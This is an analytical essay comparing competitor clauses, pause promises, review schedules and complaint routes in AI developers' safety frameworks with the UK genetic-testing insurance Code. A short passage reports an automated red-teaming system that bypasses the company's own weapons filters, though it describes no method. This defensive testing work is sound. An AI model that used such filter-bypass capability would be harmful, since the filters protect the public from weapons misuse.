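| Anthropic | Be close behind, if at least one such rival lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic then has no promise to delay | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the Board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | How it compares with rivals, how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation |
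| OpenAI | Develop or release a highly capable model without comparable safeguards | The company's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight by a board committee | That it is changing its requirements, with information to show that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's |
| Google DeepMind | Release a similarly capable model with less effective safeguards | An internal "governance function" | Nothing specifically about rivals |

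OpenAI's clause is the most demanding on paper. Before lowering any safeguard, the company must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It must also judge that lowering the safeguard does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. If OpenAI cannot find out what safeguards a secretive rival has, it has no grounds for lowering its own.

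Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, the group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Weaker safeguards could therefore look sufficient without OpenAI formally changing its requirements, so it might never have to announce a change.

The clause also covers models at OpenAI's critical level, where the company has promised to halt development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would apply stronger safeguards to the model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was revising the framework, so the clause may change. Constantin also put the computing overhead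 of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A rival that skipped such monitoring could use that computing power for research or customers, and this kind of pressure makes companies want these clauses.

Google DeepMind treats a rival's weak safeguards as one of several factors in its ordinary judgement of whether a release is acceptable, and has no separate clause that frees it from a promise. The company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already public. It can also accept weaker security for a model's weights if that security at least matches what others apply to similar models.

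For automated research, Google DeepMind does not list rivals' models among the factors that could justify a deployment, although it compares its security with theirs. If a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company aims to share information with governments. But it never has to tell the public that a rival's behaviour changed a decision. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the framework's governance section as thin, with limited accountability to outsiders. The framework does not identify the people who make up the governance function.

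### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Under Anthropic's old policy, if a model in training became capable enough to require ASL-3 security and that security was not in place, Anthropic had to pause training until it was. Safeguards against misuse by customers had to be ready before the model's release, but training could continue without them.

The escape clause was in a footnote to the rules for changing Anthropic's policy. It applied if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards in that case, because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

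Williams and Freund trace this footnote to October 2024. It broadened the exception for extreme emergencies in Anthropic's first policy to cover a much more ordinary situation, a competitor having weaker safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with several weaker or narrower ones:

- It will keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections, whatever its rivals do.
- It will publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its own safety work and grade its progress. The goals are not binding.
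- It will publish regular risk reports, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.
- It recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry but does not promise to adopt them alone.
- It will delay development in two situations that depend on its rivals.

Williams and Freund point out that this reversed Anthropic's default. The company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In terms of the two-company example, it replaced a promise that had an escape clause with a conditional promise. Anthropic can now continue when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, whereas the old policy would have kept it paused.

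The change mattered most for security. Under the old policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI research would have required, at minimum, protection against theft by state-level attackers. That protection is now a recommendation to the industry. Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic announced that it had met its new automated-research threshold. The company had defined the old threshold differently, so it is unclear whether the old policy would have forced a pause in November. But the old policy would at least have made the lack of that protection a much more pressing problem.

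### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's central argument was that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

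In the announcement, Anthropic gave three further reasons. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for a single company to implement. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

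Anthropic could have defined those later safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it rejected this option because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. That was a fair point, and keeping an impressive promise with an easy test would have misled people more than dropping the promise did.

An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

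Anthropic made this change by rewriting the policy rather than using its escape clause. By its own account, no rival had yet created the situation the clause described. Careful wording in an escape clause does little to limit a company that can also amend the promise.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Both remaining promises to delay concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, based on models it expects to build, so this part of the test is arguably satisfied already, and the rest depends on its rivals.

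If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one very soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed to get it. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The delay can therefore end before the safety work does. For example, Anthropic might be six months ahead, count any lead over two months as significant, and need ten months to make its model safe. If its rivals kept working at the same speed, it could resume after about four months, with six months of safety work still to do. The policy does not define a significant lead in months, so the company would have to choose a figure when it had the most incentive to pick one that let it resume sooner.

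A clear lead is also uncommon. Amodei himself thinks that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's other promise applies when there is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and will delay until it can.

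This promise depends on "strong evidence" about every rival's safeguards, so Anthropic has no duty under it to delay if three rivals have excellent safeguards and a fourth does not. It would also have no duty if the fourth company had good safeguards but kept the evidence secret. In the two-company example, A should pause once it is more than two-thirds confident in B. Strong evidence about every rival is a considerably higher standard, so Anthropic could decline to pause in some cases where a company with A's preferences would want to.

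Neither promise covers the case in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. This is probably the most dangerous case, and it is the one Anthropic described when it explained why it needed to change its policy.

Anthropic makes a milder promise about single improvements. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything. Williams and Freund think this promise is valuable and want other companies to copy it, because it uses competition to raise standards.

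Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its best judgement. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. The delay it announced on 30 November shows that it takes this seriously, but outsiders cannot hold it to a promise to consider pausing.

### When the Board and the Trust must approve

A risk report normally needs approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve the report.

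A weaker duty applies at an earlier stage. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because its own share is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its conclusions, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms, regardless of its marginal contribution.

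These rules improve on the old footnote because they involve people who do not run the company day to day and make it harder for the company to rely on marginal risk without saying so. Google DeepMind has no comparable published rule.

They also have gaps. Someone has to decide whether marginal risk played a major or minor role, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority the rule limits. The timing of approval is also unclear, because Anthropic publishes risk reports on a regular cycle instead of with each release, and the policy does not specify that the Board and the Trust must approve the report before the model is released.

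The value of the extra approval depends on who gives it. Mowshowitz would rather have the Trust than not, but sees little in its membership or Anthropic's past conduct to justify much confidence in it. A refusal by the Trust that cost Anthropic money would be the best evidence against his view.

### The argument that a lone pause makes things worse

The argument for competitor clauses is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Williams and Freund defend Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause by comparing it with two alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, but this would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Williams and Freund prefer dropping the promise, explaining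 why, and offering more transparency in its place, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company will not follow.

This argument is persuasive about honesty but less so about pausing, because it tends to combine two different losses. When a company falls behind, it loses money, and the world may no longer have a careful developer in the lead. Only the second loss gives the public a reason to accept the clause. If the new leader is just as careful, pausing alone costs the company's shareholders a lot of money but makes nobody less safe.

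Recent events also suggest that companies can show some restraint on their own. Besides Anthropic's delay, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI describes the decision as a competitive disadvantage, and still argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). But a short pause sets a company back much less than a long one, so these cases are weak evidence that a company could survive pausing alone for a year.

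Williams and Freund also argued in March that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been campaigning much harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, replied in effect that strong enough regulation did not look likely. Amodei has since publicly called for legislation, so the criticism now has less force.

### Why critics distrust the clauses

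Assessing each developer's marginal risk separately can miss most of the risk they create together. Suppose five developers sell equally dangerous models that together create a 10% chance of a catastrophe each year. If one withdrew its model, most people who wanted to misuse it would switch to another, and the chance would fall only to 9.5%. Each company can honestly claim that it adds just half a percentage point. But if all five withdrew, the chance would fall by the full 10 points, which is 7.5 more than the five claims combined.

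The same reasoning can lower standards across an industry. Suppose three companies' safeguards rate 9, 7 and 3 out of 10. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the first two could cite the third and drop to 4, as long as each judged that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The rule would keep them above the third company, but not near their old standards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this part of OpenAI's framework soon after the company published it.

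Mowshowitz expects that whenever stopping would be expensive, developers will use their rivals' conduct as "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead, however great the risk. He argues that being as responsible as the least responsible major competitor comforts no one. He expects Anthropic's leaders to choose to do better than that, though they have not promised to. Williams and Freund share part of this worry, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and some may now weaken their promises without adding the transparency Anthropic offered in exchange.

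Supporters can reply that the risk reports will put the problem on record, since Anthropic would have to disclose that it was relying on marginal risk in an already dangerous industry. But Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would have the effect of a pause. Governments and journalists can ignore a report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies taking it much more easily than they can ignore a company that stops selling its best product.

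Each company also judges its own exception. OpenAI's leadership decides whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, and Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its rivals is strong. Each has a commercial reason to think poorly of its competitors' safety, and usually has limited evidence because companies keep many of their safeguards secret. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". Anthropic answers that no well-established organisations yet exist to do broader reviews. Williams and Freund respond that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

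### Who relied on the old promise

The angriest criticism concerned trust. Mowshowitz objects that people had made decisions based on Anthropic's promise to pause, and that Anthropic had benefited from this. He does not argue that Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would, and he thinks the company was right to announce the change in advance instead of breaking the promise when keeping it became difficult.

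He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, had told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accused him of not having read the policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that the company and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict laws.

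Anthropic's staff gave different answers. Hubinger maintained that he had described where the lines were, not promised that they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, conceded that the early policy and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they were, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. But he rejected the claim about regulation, saying the early commitments were meant to show that such rules could work so that governments would adopt them. He also thought the new policy was better, because nobody had been able to specify sensible thresholds years in advance.

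According to Thomas, Anthropic staff were discussing something like the new approach as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public heard about it. The company may not have decided by then, but people who were considering whether to join or support it would have wanted to know.

The critics are right about the impression Anthropic gave, though the company can fairly reply that its policy had contained an exception since 2024. That exception was in a footnote, which is a poor place for a term that determines whether a promise holds. Mowshowitz concludes that a company should say so if its commitment depends on what others do. The new policy does say so, which makes it more honest than the old one, but it restrains the company less.

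Mowshowitz also said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. By Amodei's account, the delay announced in November meets the cost condition, but six weeks is short for an "extended" pause.

### Why insurers had less need of such a clause

British insurers faced a similar problem, since an insurer that was the only one to ignore genetic tests would have attracted the customers its rivals charged more. In the earlier example, ten of 10,000 customers know from a test that their chance of dying during the policy is 30% instead of 1%. If ten insurers share the customers equally, each has 1,000.

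If all ten insurers ignore test results, those ten people have no reason to prefer one company, so each insurer gets about one of them and its break-even premium rises by 2.9%, as before. If only one insurer ignores the results, all ten people go there. Its expected claims rise from 10 to 12.9, and it has to charge 29% more. Its healthier customers can then find a cheaper policy elsewhere.

The insurers accepted the same limit on the same day, through their trade body, so no member lost business to another by complying. None of them therefore needed a clause to release it if a competitor carried on.

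The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also made their promises together, but each sets its own thresholds. They would also find it harder than insurers to check on one another, because a developer that has paused cannot easily see whether its rival is still training, whereas anyone who applies for insurance can see whether the form asks about genetic tests.

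## Scheduled reviews, expiry dates and revisions

A moratorium can expire on a set date unless the parties renew it, or continue until they change it. Either party can end a fixed-term moratorium by refusing to renew it, whereas a party that wants to leave an open-ended one has to announce its withdrawal and take the blame.

Even a small risk of failure at each renewal adds up over time. Suppose an agreement limiting insurers' use of genetic test results comes up for renewal every three years, with a 5% chance each time that the parties fail to agree. Someone who takes a genetic test at 25 and applies for life insurance at 40 depends on five renewals. The chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

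The argument for an expiry date is that it forces the parties to review the terms, but they may still leave them unchanged. The British insurers' £500,000 limit has stayed the same under both systems.

### From fixed terms to an open-ended Code

The British agreement had fixed terms from 2001 until 2018. The UK government and the ABI describe the last version before the Code as expiring every three years unless extended. In practice, they renewed the agreement early. In March 2005, for example, they extended a moratorium that still had 20 months to run.

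The expiry dates may still have worried patients. Genomics Education Programme's *Counselling the code*, a resource for NHS staff, says the dates caused "great uncertainty", which contributed to many patients delaying or declining tests. It gives no figures for this. Some patients apparently still delay tests because of insurance, years after the expiry date was removed, so expiry dates can't have been the only cause.

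The government and the ABI made the Code open-ended to give longer-term certainty to customers, whose policies can run for decades. Existing customers would keep their protection even if the Code ended, so certainty matters most to people who have taken a genetic test but not yet bought insurance.

An open-ended agreement does not fully provide that certainty. Under the extension agreed in 2011, patients knew what the rules would be until 2017, whereas the Code is not legally binding and sets no notice period for ending it. Requiring three years' notice would combine the advantages of fixed-term and open-ended agreements.

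### What a review of the Code may change

The UK government and the ABI review the Code together every three years and publish annual reports in between. They can use a review to clarify how complaints and monitoring work, check the financial limits, and update the Code for changes in medicine or the insurance market. Changes take effect as soon as they are public, unless the review specifies otherwise.

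Two principles are off limits without "a fundamental rethink" of the Code:

- Insurers will not require or pressure applicants to take a genetic test, whether predictive or diagnostic.
- Insurers may consider predictive results only for the very largest policies, and only for conditions with a proven and strong link to a relevant risk.

Neither principle contains a number, so an ordinary review could lower the £500,000 limit, provided the policies above it still counted as the very largest. The Code also doesn't define a fundamental rethink, so the protection is mainly political. A government that wanted to abandon one of the principles would have to admit it was reopening the whole agreement.

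The Code gives three examples of events that could end the two sides' mutual support for it:

- The government makes a policy decision that prevents it from endorsing the insurers' commitments.
- The ABI concludes that anti-selection is threatening its members' ability to offer affordable insurance.
- The parties cannot agree on an application to add a condition.

Any of these could lead to a wider public debate about genetic tests and insurance. The government and the ABI have promised to explain the implications clearly, but they have not promised to keep the existing rules in place during the debate.

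### The reviews of 2022 and 2025

The first review was due in 2021, but the UK government and the ABI postponed it because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They thought the delay was acceptable because nobody had raised an urgent concern. The government published the review in December 2022. It drew on a workshop with officials from the four UK nations, NHS England, charities, patient organisations and insurers.

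Participants found the Code's wording confusing, and some questioned the line between predictive and diagnostic tests. Suppose a healthy woman learns that she has a gene variant that raises her risk of breast cancer, and her doctors start giving her yearly scans. The test was predictive when she took it, but if the scans count as managing a condition, an insurer might argue that the result has become diagnostic. The classification could affect what she pays because, whatever the size of the policy, insurers can use a diagnostic result but must ignore a predictive result for breast cancer.

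The government's 2023 call for evidence also covered these definitions. Most respondents thought they could use them to recognise a predictive test (61%) or a diagnostic one (67%), but more than 70% said they would be unsure how to classify certain tests. Almost half of the health professionals who responded used other categories in their work. The definitions seem to work for typical cases but not for difficult ones, which are the most likely to cause disputes.

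Two more workshops followed, in 2024 and June 2025. Participants wanted new definitions but disagreed about the wording. In the second review, dated 2025 but published in March 2026, the UK government judged the Code "largely fit for purpose" and promised four actions before the next review in 2028:

1. Convene a group from across the sector to review the definitions of both kinds of test.
2. Add research and ethical considerations to the process for approving a new condition.
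3. Work with the ABI to improve the consumer guide, including an explanation of why Huntington's disease is on the list.
4. Gather evidence on how many people avoid tests or research studies because of insurance, how this affects their health and their relatives' health, and what policies might help.

The UK government completed the second action two weeks after publishing the review. Its update history for the Code shows no other change to the text since 2018.

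The fourth action is overdue, because the government still has only anecdotal evidence that insurance deters people from testing. Without better evidence, it cannot tell whether the Code reassures people enough or whether a higher financial limit would reassure them more.

The reviews have been better at identifying problems than at solving them. If the new group settles the definitions just before the 2028 review, six years will have passed since the first review raised the problem. In 2022 the ABI also hoped to publish how many predictive results had helped customers, but its figures in the second review still did not show this. The delays have done little obvious harm, since insurers are largely content and few customers complain.

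Technology may make such delays more harmful. The government noted in the second review that AI can make highly accurate predictions about health from existing data, without a genetic test. An insurer might use such predictions to learn much of what the Code was meant to keep from it, while still obeying every rule about test results. The government has promised to monitor this, but none of its four actions deals with it directly.

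### A 60-day pause that lasted a year

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would voluntarily pause work that might make H5N1 bird flu more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had modified the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that such a virus could escape, or that someone could use the published methods to make a weapon. The researchers wanted to give governments and international organisations time to discuss the work.

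The pause ran past its planned 60 days. A meeting at the World Health Organization in February 2012 supported extending it, and the researchers did not declare it over until 23 January 2013. By then the WHO had issued recommendations on laboratory safety, and authorities in several countries had reviewed the conditions for such work. The researchers asked colleagues not to resume in countries that had not yet decided on their conditions, including the United States. The US government was still preparing its rules for funding the research, which it published the following month.

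The pause therefore ended in each country once its authorities had made a decision, rather than on the original date. The short initial term probably made it easier for scientists to join, because they were risking only two months' work. But a group that agrees to a short pause before deciding what must happen during it may face a harder negotiation when it expires. Anthropic's delay of "at least" six weeks is similar in that the company has set a minimum length but has not published a test for ending it.

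### How AI developers revise their policies

AI developers revise their safety frameworks far more often than the British government revises the Code. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 134 days in 2026. The table is based on the changelog Anthropic publishes with the policy.

| Version | Date | Main changes that made it stricter | Main changes that made it looser |
|---|---|---|---|
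| 3.0 | 24 February | Required regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Dropped the general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April | None | Chose the more demanding reading of the automated-research threshold |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | None |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Included less extreme disasters in the higher biological weapons threshold | None clear from the changelog |
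| 3.4 | 8 July | Required the company to disclose each redaction in a public risk report | Narrowed the research threshold; let fewer staff see unredacted reports |

Several of these changes gave outsiders more information or the Trust more power, so frequent revision is not necessarily a sign of bad faith. But a reader who relied on the February policy would have had to check it four more times by July. Anthropic then did not revise the policy for at least five months, apart from any changes to its separate list of goals.

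OpenAI's April 2025 framework commits the company to a review at least once a year. An internal safety group examines proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework commits the company to an update at least once a year, or sooner if the company has reason to think that the framework is no longer adequate or that the company has not been following it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, so annual review is no longer purely voluntary for them.

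### Calendar dates and events

Reviews can be scheduled or triggered by events. The Code relies mostly on scheduled reviews, which suits an industry whose risks emerge over decades. AI changes much faster. In Anthropic's example, the combined effect of more computing power and better methods grows ninefold each year, which would amount to 729-fold growth in the three years between reviews of the Code.

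Anthropic therefore uses both scheduled reviews and reviews triggered by events. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

With the regular reports alone, the public could be relying on information that is seven months old by the time the next report appears. Since July, reports have been allowed to use a cutoff date for the company's models up to 30 days before publication, and the next report may come six months later. Over seven months, the combined measure would grow about 3.6-fold at the normal rate in Anthropic's example, and about 13-fold at twice that rate.

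Event triggers can close this gap because they come sooner when progress speeds up. Under its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had to test a model comprehensively after a fourfold increase in the combined measure, or once six months of improvements made after initial training had accumulated. A fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months at the normal rate, so the six-month limit would usually come first. If the rate doubled, the increase would take about 3.8 months and would trigger testing before the six-month limit.

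The weakness of event triggers is that someone has to decide whether the event has happened. Anthropic's current policy sets no numerical threshold, and the company itself determines whether a model is "significantly more capable". A calendar date is much harder to dispute. A sensible policy would keep both, with a fixed date as a backstop in case the developer fails to recognise an important event.

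Mowshowitz objects that the policy has no gate that a model must pass before release, which he considers its most important omission. The Responsible Scaling Officer does approve relevant release decisions internally. But if the public analysis appears on the day of the release, outsiders have no time to find a mistake in it before customers start using the model.

### Who takes part and how much warning they get

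Outsiders can give their views in the British reviews but have no vote. The second review involved clinicians, genetic counsellors, patient groups and researchers as well as insurers. According to the Genomics Education Programme, some respondents to the government's call for evidence wanted to abolish the whole list of exceptions, including the one for Huntington's disease. The government kept the list, but because the reviews are scheduled, opponents know when they can make their case again.

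Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to its policy, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust. The company does not promise to consult anyone outside, but it says it issued version 3.1 after readers noticed unclear wording in version 3.0. If it had published a draft a month earlier, readers could have found the problem before the policy took effect.

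Anthropic only has to publish a new version of its safety policy on or before the day it takes effect. It gives customers more warning about changes to the rules that apply to them. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) appeared on 8 October and took effect five weeks later, on 12 November. Customers need time to adapt their products, but employees, investors and governments also make decisions based on the safety policy. California's law does not require advance notice either. It gives a large developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the change and the reasons for it.

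A good public record partly makes up for the lack of warning. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, often with the changes marked, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of safety goals that the company has completed or significantly changed.

One of these goals was for Anthropic to build an internal method that could bypass its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, and it removed the goal from the list. Readers can compare this result with the goal Anthropic set in February, but they have to trust the company's own test.

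### Loosening a rule as it begins to bind

A developer has the strongest reason to weaken a rule when the rule is about to constrain it. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its next policy extended the interval to six months. The company disclosed the lapse and explained that the shorter interval had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. The explanation is believable, and three days probably made no difference to safety, but the company still responded to missing a deadline by relaxing it.

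Another change came at a more awkward time, eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. On 14 May 2025, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees who might steal a model. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which they could do without stealing it. Few employees could steal a model anyway. The argument may be right, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the standard did not yet apply to any of Anthropic's models.

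The evidence is mixed. Anthropic narrowed its research threshold in July 2026, when its models were already close to it. But in November it declared that it had met the threshold, rather than rewording it again. This is a weak test, because meeting the threshold did not require the company to stop.

A developer could reduce the temptation by adapting the Code's protection for existing customers. Because the old rules still govern old policies, an insurer cannot save money on those policies by changing the rules later. A developer could similarly promise that the framework in force when it starts training a model will govern that model until release, unless a later version is stricter. This would sometimes leave the developer with a badly written rule for several months, so it could let an outside body approve an earlier change, with the reasons published before the change took effect.

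## Complaints, monitoring and independent checks

Suppose a woman applies for £300,000 of life insurance and mentions that a predictive test found a gene variant linked to breast cancer. Under the Code, the insurer must ignore that result, but it quotes her well above the standard price. Her mother had breast cancer, and insurers may consider family history, so she cannot tell from the price whether the insurer also used the test result.

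The UK government and the ABI set out what she can do:

1. She asks the insurer whether the test result affected its decision and, if so, how. The insurer has to answer in writing within 10 working days.
2. If the answer suggests a breach, she complains to the insurer. It consults its nominated genetics underwriter, the senior employee responsible for applying the Code, and sends her a final decision with reasons within a further 10 working days. It also has to tell her what she can do next.
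3. If she has bought the policy, she can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service free of charge. She has to believe that the insurer's mistake has caused, or may cause, a financial loss or material distress or inconvenience.
4. She can sue.

The insurer should complete its part within four weeks. The Code mentions the Ombudsman only for contracts that the customer has concluded, so it does not offer that step to people whom the insurer refused or who could not afford the price, though they may need it most. Their remaining option is to go to court. Because the Code is not legally binding, they would probably have to show that the insurer had broken some other rule, such as data protection or equality law.

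### The insurers' records

Each insurer's genetics underwriter keeps a log of every application in which someone discloses a genetic test result. The log records the condition, the type of test, the result, and who disclosed it (the customer, a family doctor or a medical adviser). It also records the insurer's decision and the reason for it. A second log lists complaints about breaches.

Once a year, the company's chief underwriter or head of compliance confirms to the ABI that the company still complies with the Code. The company also reports how many test results and complaints it received, and gives details of each complaint after closing it.

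The Code does not provide for anyone outside the company to inspect the logs. An inspector would find them useful but incomplete. The Code suggests recording medical history, family history and non-medical information as reasons for a decision. An underwriter who let a forbidden result influence the price could record "family history", and the entry would look normal. To detect this, an inspector would have to compare the woman in the example with applicants who had the same family history but no test result.

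### What five complaints can show

Insurers recorded 8,281 genetic test results and five complaints in 2024, or about six complaints per 10,000 results, according to the UK government. In 2023, they recorded 7,453 results and three complaints. There were too few complaints for the increase to mean anything. Insurers and their customers resolved all eight complaints between themselves, but the government did not report whether any insurer had broken the Code.

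Even if all five complaints in 2024 concerned the 2,700 predictive results, that would be only one complaint for every 540.

The government took the low number as a sign that the Code was reassuring people, and it may be right. Insurers have had little commercial reason to break the Code and would risk their ABI membership if they did. Anyone can also see whether an application form asks a forbidden question.

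But an applicant cannot see how an underwriter arrived at a price. If insurers misused 2% of the predictive results, or 54 of them, and one in eleven affected applicants worked this out and complained, there would be about five complaints. There would also be five if insurers had misused no results and five customers had misunderstood the rules. In 2001, MPs' questions, rather than customers' complaints, largely exposed the faults in insurers' policies.

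Some people with genetic conditions struggle to buy insurance. The Centre for Personalised Medicine's *The changing landscape of genetics and insurance in the UK* (2024) found that genetic information had not had wide-ranging effects on insurers' decisions, but that many individuals had struggled to get affordable cover. Insurers can legitimately charge more because of a diagnosis or a family history, so these difficulties are not evidence of breaches. They do show that the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people have a problem.

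A small audit would be much more informative. If an inspector checked 300 randomly chosen predictive results and found no misuse, they could be about 95% confident that insurers had misused fewer than 1% of all such results, because at a misuse rate of 1%, a sample that size would show no misuse only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The ABI could pay for such an audit every three years and publish the result with the scheduled review.

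### Reports from AI companies' staff

Anthropic also has a process for reporting breaches, but only its staff can use it. Under the policy that took effect in July 2026, staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a Board member.

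The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms, and protect the person who reported it from retaliation. It updates the Board every quarter on all reports, including those it could not substantiate. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the Board promptly, and it may notify the public.

Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. Employees may want to take a concern outside the company if they get no satisfactory answer internally.

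Anthropic's process for handling reports of policy breaches has no fixed deadline and no outside appeal. Anthropic also doesn't promise to tell the person who made the report what it found, whereas an insurer has to give a customer its decision and reasons. The Responsible Scaling Officer receives reports of breaches but also approves releases and interprets the policy, so an employee who thinks the officer has misread the policy would do better to report to the other recipient.

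At least 200 employees can read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports, so some of them should notice if the public version leaves out something important. Few of an insurer's customers could notice a comparable omission.

About once a year, Anthropic also pays an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This is more independent than an insurer's yearly confirmation, which comes from one of its own executives. But because the review covers only procedure, the reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published a report on time and sent it to the Board without checking whether the report was right about the danger. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the review.

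### Whistleblowers and complaints under the law

California's SB 53 protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. The employees need reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, which is more than Anthropic promises in its policy.

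The law's definition leaves out many people who might notice a problem. Employees in jobs it doesn't cover have to rely on California's general protection for people who report illegal conduct. Contractors are in a weaker position, although they may be the first to see a failure. During Anthropic's eleven-month filter gap, for example, contractors were using the unfiltered models.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, former workers and job applicants as well as employees. It has applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Act also lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the European Commission's AI Office about the model's developer. These companies may have a strong interest in complaining, since they could be liable if their products malfunction, but they may also depend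 on the developer.

| Route | Who can use it | Who receives the complaint | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | Applicants and customers | The insurer, then the Ombudsman or a court in some cases | 10 working days for an explanation and 10 more for a decision |
| Anthropic's policy | Staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a director | None, but the company promises to investigate promptly |
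| SB 53 | Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities | Monthly updates on anonymous internal reports at large developers |
| EU AI Act | Companies that build on a general-purpose model | The AI Office | None |

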